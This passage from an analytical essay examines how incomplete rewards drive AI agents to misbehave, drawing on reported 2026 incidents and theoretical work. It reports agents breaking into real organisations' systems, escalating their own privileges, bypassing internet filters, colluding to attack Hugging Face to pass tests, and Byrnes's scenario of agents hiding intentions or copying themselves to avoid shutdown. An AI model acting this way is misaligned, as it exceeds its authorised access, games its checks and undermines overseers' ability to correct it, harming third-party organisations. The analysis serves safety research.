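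Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that maximised only its own score would normally refuse. The agents recruited for these trials often had little to lose, because their budget was nearly spent or they already expected the scorer to disqualify them. Even so, they seem to have acted more from a general habit of collaborating than from a calculation about reward. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to settings without that tool.

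### How sharing shortens the search

The argument from limited experience depends on each learner searching alone. But if many blind learners looking for the 12-step plan share a message board, and whoever completes a step posts it for the rest, they can find the steps one at a time, as if the reward had risen after each correct step. This cuts the search from quadrillions of attempts to a few hundred.

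The effect is in the same direction for real agents, although they don't choose blindly and correct steps are rarely so easy to recognise. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. On the board, one agent found a set of logins, another found a way to run commands, and hundreds more built on their work. Limits on a single learner's experience therefore offer much less protection when many copies run at once and can communicate.

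Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew soon joined it. They had read the same messages and mostly ran on the same model, so their decisions were far from independent. In an estimate of how often such attacks happen, the 700 attackers are therefore closer to one event than to 700.

### What training had rewarded

Nobody was training these agents during the test, so their reward wasn't shaping them then. The link to an incomplete reward is their earlier training, which OpenAI reviewed after the attack.

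In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a local website and make its "updated" time show a particular value, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that it could give itself full control of the machine, and changed the time that way. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it. Both agents received a positive reward. The reward was based on the finished result and had no effective penalty for exceeding the task's limits, just as the factory's reward counted production and omitted maintenance.

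Some of the forbidden behaviour had started on real infrastructure. On 8 May, an agent in a training run couldn't finish a spreadsheet task because it needed linked files from the internet and had no connection. It attacked the shared software store to get one, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had gained internet access, and some used Hugging Face logins that other people had exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this use of the logins to the July attack, which happened in a different set of runs.

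OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing increased over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The share of serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also rose sharply. This counts against imitation as the whole explanation, because the agent learned from human data in pretraining, which ended before the run began, and so can't account for a change during it. Growing skill might account for some of the increase, because an agent that explores better will find more openings even if it is no more inclined to use them. To separate skill from inclination, OpenAI would have to train a second copy without the faulty tasks and compare the two.

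Impossible tasks seem to have been the main trigger. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents also became more likely to take part as they spent more time reasoning. This fits the ImpossibleBench results, in which GPT-5 cheated far less when it could stop and call a person.

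OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents. That combination may be rare, but none of the three conditions is rare on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to ensure that every problem in a training run of this size has an honest solution. Developers deliberately train agents to persist and to work together, because customers want both.

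Both investigations have weaknesses. OpenAI was examining its own conduct. The outside team spent only six days on site, could not run the main model, and had no remit to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read about 1,300 long transcripts. Wijk and colleagues caught that model making errors and warn that it may have described the other agents too charitably.

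### Three breaches and a false belief

The attack prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. In every case, the model's task was to find a flag by breaking into a fictional target. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular.

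The three models behaved differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason. It obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model's early reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
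- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and it found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. That interpretation is reasonable for the research model's run. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after it no longer held the false belief, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also has an interest in this interpretation. It cautions that three isolated incidents can't establish that newer models behave better, even though only the newest model stopped unprompted.

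The omission here was in the prompt, which specified what the model should find but did not limit where it could look. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the internet access. A more complete training reward might have taught the models to check before acting, but it would not have corrected the false statement in the prompt. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database made a similar error when it assumed its command would affect only a test copy.

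The same kind of mistake may have affected several developers at once. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that some of Irregular's supposedly fake networks were connected to the real internet, and that models from OpenAI and Meta were being tested as well as Anthropic's.

### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident between 25 and 28 July in which agents in its cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

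The testers gave these agents internet access. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute deliberately made the conditions permissive and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. In the most serious action, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. It does not establish how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

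The institute published its number of runs, 122, so we can calculate that models took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of them. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The rate also varied greatly by model. Five of the seven models tested took no unsanctioned action. If the runs were divided evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in roughly half of its runs.

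Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in early August that two testing bodies, one of them the institute, had found more attempts by models to compromise outside systems, and that some had succeeded. The attempts the institute found had all failed, so the successful ones presumably came from the other tester.

### Cases from the autumn

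More breaches came to light in October. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that AI models being tested had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records, including business records. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, did not name the victims or the AI companies. It said the agents had exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks, but we don't know what those tasks were, so we can't tell whether they involved hacking. The article also says OpenAI had apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website.

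A case from 20 October is more informative about causes, although the evidence for it is weaker. It appears in AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language article that relies on a report by the news site BleepingComputer. The research company Trajectory Labs wanted to see how agents handle a task with no solution. It asked them to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up.

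About 40 agents probed Epoch AI's live website for administrator logins and private evaluation records. Some posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and returned to the real one. Epoch AI set up a decoy and a channel for agents to message its staff. In three hours, it recorded 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

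An impossible task and an order to keep going led these agents to hack, even though nobody had told them to. But the order was extreme, and few users would write one like it.

### Weighing the explanations

| Case | Access | Was reward being optimised? | Extent of harm | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, 2025 | A sandbox from which the agent reached outside networks | Yes | Diverted processors and an unauthorised outside connection | Imitation of recorded commands |
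| OpenAI training runs, May 2026 | Sandboxes with a shared software store, some with web access | Yes | Unauthorised internet access and use of exposed logins | Broken tasks, trained habit of collaborating |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A sandbox with a shared software store | No, but earlier training had rewarded similar acts | Breached production systems, copied private code and data | Hacking tasks, many of them impossible |
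| Anthropic's three incidents, from April 2026 | Open internet, by mistake | No | Three organisations breached | Instruction to attack, false statement about access |
| UK tests, July 2026 | Open internet, on purpose | No | Failed attempts, no known damage | Hacking tasks, misuse filters off |
| Indian organisations, disclosed October 2026 | Live business systems | Not disclosed | Confidential records read | Not disclosed |
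| Trajectory Labs, October 2026 | Open internet | No | Repeated attempts on a live site | Impossible task, order never to stop |

The worst damage came from agents that nobody was training at the time, which bears on whether the pursuit of reward matters once training ends. The Hugging Face attackers had no reward signal to seize, but they went to great lengths to improve their test score even though it would not have changed them. Training seems to have left them with a habit of making tasks count as passed that doesn't depend on a live reward.

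Misconfigured tests better explain how far the agents got than why they tried. In the Anthropic incidents, the mistake explains much of both, since most of the attacks would have been acceptable if the prompt had been true. At OpenAI, however, the agents knew the limits and worked to get around them. In a summary of its findings, OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

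In three of these cases the agent had been instructed to attack, which partly explains its behavior and limits how well the results carry over to ordinary work. An agent that has spent hours breaking into fictional systems is more likely to break into a real one than an agent preparing a tax return. The May training runs are important because the agent was working on a spreadsheet task, which had nothing to do with hacking, and still tried to break through a barrier when it got stuck.

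Imitation probably contributes to all of these cases, because the agents are very unlikely to have learned such skills from rewards alone. It is the leading explanation only for ROME, where the actions had no visible purpose.

The evidence that an incomplete reward was a cause is strongest for OpenAI. The company has examples of forbidden acts that earned reward, similar acts became more common during training, and agents later used the same kind of methods in an attack. There is some evidence for each link, but no controlled experiment connects them. For ROME, what the reward left out explains why nothing discouraged the behaviour. For the remaining cases, nobody has published enough about the models' training to judge.

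### How many runs passed without incident

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which the leading AI companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. We can't calculate the risk per run without knowing how many runs the agents completed. The rate would be about one incident in 23,000 runs if they had completed a million, and one in 23 million if they had completed a billion.

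Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, a rate roughly 1,900 times lower than in the British tests. This comparison may be misleading, because the review covered every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and many of those runs may have had no working connection. If only 600 had one, the rate among them was 1%. For the Hugging Face attack, the total is given only as "tens of thousands" of agents, so the share that took part can only be estimated as a range. It was about 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and under 1% if there were 90,000.

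The count of incidents is also too low, by an unknown amount. None of the Indian organisations had noticed the intrusions, and neither had the two victims Anthropic could reach. Anthropic found incidents dating back to April only because OpenAI's disclosure in July led it to look. Developers who haven't searched their records may have had similar incidents.

Rates from these tests don't carry over directly to products either, because the testers had switched off safeguards that customers normally have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in its products. But agents run very often, and if 3% of runs went out of bounds without those protections, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 300 in every million.

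METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, they could give the same tasks to a model before and after reinforcement learning, with and without an honest way to succeed, and count how many runs went wrong and how many did not.

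## Whether early harmlessness leaves time to correct the reward

Even if early learners are too limited to do much damage, that only postpones the problem unless designers use the time to improve the reward, or to find out how strongly an agent can safely optimize a reward they know is incomplete.

### Rewards that users adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that agents will soon learn mostly from their own experience instead of human data. The rewards would come from existing measures such as costs, exam results or energy use. A single fixed measure would be a poor objective for a general assistant, so they suggest a neural network that combines several measures to suit the user's request. For somebody who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would adjust the combination according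 to how satisfied the user says they are, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

On a podcast, Silver applied the idea to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He said that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, it would change what it was optimising as soon as the paperclips began to cause distress. He also said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

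Correcting the reward while the agent is still harmless is much like continually updating the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Both fail if the agent resists changes to its reward or acts faster than people can respond.

### When noticing and fixing stops working

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement learners of this kind, thinks the plan would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a strong optimiser could exploit every reward the network might choose, whichever of the 100 measures it combined. The agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and improve the sleep score by drugging the user. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback.

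Developers who noticed the paint shaker could change the reward. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop: developers train an agent, watch what it does, turn it off if they don't like the result, and try again with a different reward or environment. He says the loop works well today and will keep working for a while. It fails once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the developers' intervention and work around it, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. The agent might then hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer. Until that point, the developers would see better demonstrations and higher profits.

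Byrnes also doubts that early warnings would save developers. If they caught an agent trying to conceal something, they would probably train away the visible behaviour and think they had solved the problem. METR raised a similar concern about punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating.

His argument is about agents that get almost all their behaviour from reinforcement learning and keep learning while they work. He thinks current language models are different because they get most of their habits from human text, and he accepts their apparent kindness as some evidence of real kindness. How current agents have behaved is therefore only an indirect test of his prediction.

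Designers could also limit the reward to the short term, for example to the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this might remove much of the incentive to overpower people, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want from these agents.

### Would a bad reward also hold back progress?

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought that reward hacking might limit its own danger. An agent that writes convincing but worthless research papers doesn't advance research, so developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents. Much of that solution might also help with safety.

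In reply, Byrnes described a reward button. The owner tells the agent to make a billion dollars, waits, checks the bank account, and presses the button only when sure that the money is real, so nobody has to define a detailed measure of good business. The agent has to learn from rare, delayed rewards, but Byrnes expects general AI to need that ability anyway. The arrangement works until the agent can take control of the button.

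The commenter objected that human checking is slow and would lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. But he doubted that the button would produce good safety research, because people can find a wrong argument about alignment convincing and have no bank balance to check it against.

Byrnes's argument seems stronger on this point. Commercial pressure corrects flaws that the customer notices and dislikes, but it does much less about damage to other people or damage that appears after the customer has paid. The owner of the grid agent with the loosened safety thresholds would be pleased with it for years, because outages would fall.

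Another commenter accepted that patches will eventually fail and asked how capable agents will be when that happens. If agents can already do good alignment research by then, people will have had help with the problem. If patches fail before agents can automate AI research at all, the failures will force developers to invest in safety. The danger is that patches fail in between, when agents can speed up AI research but not the research that would make them safe. Someone else replied that companies don't learn the necessary lessons from their failures.

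*METR Time Horizons* estimated that the length of tasks agents can complete was growing about tenfold a year. Suppose developers first notice a dangerous habit when agents can handle one-day tasks. At that growth rate, they have about two years to correct it if correction stops working when agents can handle 100-day tasks, but less than six months if it stops working at three-day tasks. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

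### Failures that testing can miss

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations won't trust a system with consequential decisions until it has proved itself in less important work. They therefore expect a system that takes instructions too literally to fail visibly while the stakes are low. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

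The opposing worry is that a system may pass early tests because it is still too weak to fail them dangerously. Karnofsky (2016) described this worry in a passage that Loosemore quoted in order to reject it. The passage is from *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained why Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, planned to make AI risk a priority. Karnofsky imagined a successor to DeepMind's Atari player that was no longer confined to a game. It could set its own reward sensor to the maximum and avoid being shut down, but it might need considerable skill and a lot of real-world data to discover this. Until then, it would look safe in tests. Karnofsky's rough impression was still that a catastrophe of this kind was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions.

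Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for failures caused by poor understanding, which should become rarer as systems improve. Karnofsky is concerned with failures that require skill. The result of a test for these failures depends on how close the system already is to succeeding. Suppose, in the earlier example of the harmful 12-step plan, that developers test each new model 1,000 times.

| Chance of the right action at each step | Runs that complete the plan | Chance that 1,000 tests include a completed plan | Runs that complete the first three steps |
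|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 1.9 million | 0.05% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 4,096 | 22% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 15 | Almost 100% | 51% |

Developers who counted only completed plans would almost certainly pass the weakest model. If customers then ran it a million times, the chance that at least one run completed the plan would be about 41%. But about 27 of the 1,000 test runs would have completed the first three steps, so anyone who read the records would have plenty of warning.

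Gradual adoption can therefore reveal even a skilled failure early, provided that people look for partial attempts and the agent doesn't hide them. It helps less if a new model is much more capable than the last. If a developer went straight from the first row to the third, the plan would go from almost never succeeding to succeeding in about 7% of runs.

### A little optimisation of a poor reward

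Instead of correcting the reward, designers can limit how strongly the agent optimises it. Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a much weaker optimiser than the perfectly informed maximiser in their Theorem 1.

The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, which look equally good to somebody who knows nothing about the environment. It then shifts towards policies with a higher proxy reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Marklund and colleagues show that the best compromise is

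$$P_\lambda(\pi)=\frac{P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}}{Z}$$

Here P₀ is the starting distribution over policies, f̂(π) is the expected proxy reward of policy π, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. λ represents optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at its starting distribution, and as λ grows it comes closer to picking the policy with the highest proxy reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same kind of formula for language models, with the original model's distribution over answers in place of P₀.

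The theorem shows that, however low a limit we set on the information a proxy carries about the true reward, the agent does better on average than the best uninformed policy for some proxy within that limit and some positive λ. The only substantial condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

To prove this, Marklund and colleagues build a proxy by adding random noise to a small fraction of the true reward. The noise is as likely to favour good policies as bad ones, so its effects cancel on average when the learner optimises the proxy very slightly. The fraction of true reward always favours good policies, so the true reward increases on average.

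An invented example shows the effect of optimizing the proxy reward more strongly. An agent starts with an equal chance of following any of 10,000 policies. Of these, 5,000 do nothing, and their proxy reward and true value are both 0. Another 4,999 do useful work, and both are 1. The remaining policy exploits a flaw in the proxy reward, so it has a proxy reward of 3 but a true value of −10.

| λ | Chance of useful work | Chance of the exploit | Average true value |
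|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.1% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 87% | 1.0% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 88% | 7.1% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 62% | 37% | −3.07 |
| 5 | 18% | 81% | −7.96 |

A designer who measured only useful work would prefer λ = 3 to λ = 2, although the average true value is much lower at λ = 3. The safe amount of pressure also depends on how bad the exploit is. If the exploit's true value were −100, the average would already be slightly below zero at λ = 2.

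Theorem 3 proves that a useful setting exists but doesn't identify it or show how much it helps, and the benefit may be tiny. With a million possible outcomes and a limit of one bit of information, the proxy in the proof could contain only about a thousandth of the true reward, even if the true rewards were spread as widely as the model allows. A small amount of optimization would then bring roughly a thousandth of the benefit that the same amount would bring with the true reward.

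The proof also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the true reward, but the errors in an underspecified reward are often related to it. If policies earn more proxy reward by sacrificing something valuable, even slightly optimising the proxy may do harm. More generally, the first bit of optimisation helps if the proxy reward and the true value are positively correlated among the agent's initial behaviours. Designers can check this on a sample of ordinary behaviour, but Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations showed that a good correlation there doesn't reveal where the true value will start to fall.

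Developers limit how strongly an agent optimizes its reward by stopping training early or by keeping its behavior close to an earlier model's. Both methods also lead the agent to find fewer of the good strategies that people haven't thought of.

### Staying close to a model of people

Developers usually keep a language model close to its pretrained version by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Making an action certain adds about log₂(1/q) bits of divergence, where q is the probability that the pretrained model would take it. A one-in-a-million action adds about 20 bits, and a one-in-10³⁰ action adds about 100. If the pretrained model almost never does something catastrophic, an agent limited to a small divergence will almost never do it either.

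*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) points out a weakness in this reasoning. People may trust certain human demonstrators to avoid certain bad outcomes, but the pretrained model only predicts what those demonstrators would do. An agent can stay close to the model's predictions and still act very differently from the demonstrators.

Training penalizes a predictor heavily for ruling out something that people do, but very little for allowing something they never do. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.1% to an action people never take, the error adds only about 0.0014 bits to its loss each time. An agent that takes this action with certainty diverges from the predictor by about 10 bits, but its divergence from the people themselves would be infinite.

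The paper's main theorem suggests that more data may not solve this. It considers an ideal predictor that entertains every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave and gives shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted the demonstrators well so far.
2. Build a rival that makes exactly the same predictions until some simple event happens for the first time, after which it predicts that the demonstrators will pursue the agent's reward almost perfectly.
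3. Describing the event and the new behaviour makes the program longer by, say, 200 bits. The predictor therefore gives the rival about 2⁻²⁰⁰ times as much weight.
4. No amount of past data can reduce that ratio, because the two hypotheses have always made the same predictions.
5. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour at a cost of about 200 bits, however safe the demonstrators were.

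The figure of 200 bits is invented, and 2⁻²⁰⁰ is extremely small. But the budget covers everything the agent ever does. An agent that writes a million tokens and may diverge by only 0.001 bits on each has a total budget of 1,000 bits, five times the 200 it needs.

New events don't run out either. For example, the first day of a new decade is easy to describe but has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that as time passes, the simplest event yet to happen becomes more complicated only extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car developers, who keep running into unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

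The agent will become dangerous only if it is also clever enough to find strategies for controlling its reward, and only if those strategies are the only way to get close to the maximum reward. A tight enough budget for the agent's whole lifetime would also prevent it from becoming dangerous. Real networks aren't ideal predictors, and nobody has shown that they assign meaningful probability to people suddenly becoming reward maximisers on the first day of a new decade.

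To see whether this matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Mixtral-8x7B, a strong language model at the time, while penalising divergence from its original version. The original model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. They call the result "not catastrophic, but it is bad". The experiment supports the claim that a predictor allows simple behaviours people wouldn't choose. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly the maximum reward are simple, and they acknowledge that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

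Byrnes makes a related point about weak optimisers. As he understands it, a language model trained hard against a learned reward without such a penalty ends up printing the same word over and over, which is useless but harmless. An agent limited just as loosely could be much more dangerous if it had better strategies available.

Switching to another measure of distance can make things worse. Suppose a designer limited the total difference in probability between the agent and the demonstrators to 5%. The agent could then seize control of its reward 5% of the time, even if the demonstrators would never do so and the designer had a perfect model of them. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a predictor that asks for help when it is uncertain about what people would do, much as Mentee asked its mentor. In theory this avoids the problem. They couldn't test the ideal version because it takes too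 much computation to run.

The incidents of 2026 suggest a simpler problem. A pretrained model learns from text by people who might misbehave, so hacking may already be fairly close to what it predicts. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about a model that imitates people who would never misbehave, and developers haven't built one yet.

### What the warnings of 2026 led to

Much of the bad behaviour appeared early, in settings where it did limited damage. Testers and developers knew of o3's cheating and ROME's mining in 2025, and an agent attacked OpenAI's shared software store two months before the attack on Hugging Face. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it counts against the fear that the first sign of trouble would be a catastrophe.

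But a warning helps only if somebody sees it and acts on it. Anthropic's records contained evidence of its models' break-ins for months before the company looked.

Byrnes was too optimistic about the near term. In 2025 he told a commenter that he expected companies to correct o3's dishonesty in the very near future without new ideas. METR's 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that the problem hadn't gone away.

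After the Hugging Face attack, developers paused some training as well as patching individual tasks. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

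The pauses gave the companies time to tighten their controls, but incidents continued. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI's large run went ahead, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links this second pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

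A pause or stricter network filters won't change the reward or the habits that training has already produced, and an agent that still gains from outside help has a reason to look for another way out. The September escape fits the argument about patched failures, although we can't tell from one case how many attempts the new controls stopped.

OpenAI could also still stop the run. Byrnes predicts a failure in which the agent has already planned around the people who might switch it off, and neither pause met with that kind of resistance. Correction was still possible in September 2026, but it was slow and incomplete, and it came after agents had damaged other organisations' systems.

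In one case, a company found the problem in testing, before the public had access. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up a product launch, so the commenter who thought companies never learn from failures was too pessimistic. But a correction at one company doesn't protect people from other companies' models. If Trajectory Labs identified its agents correctly, the agents that attacked Epoch AI's website in October ran on a Google model.
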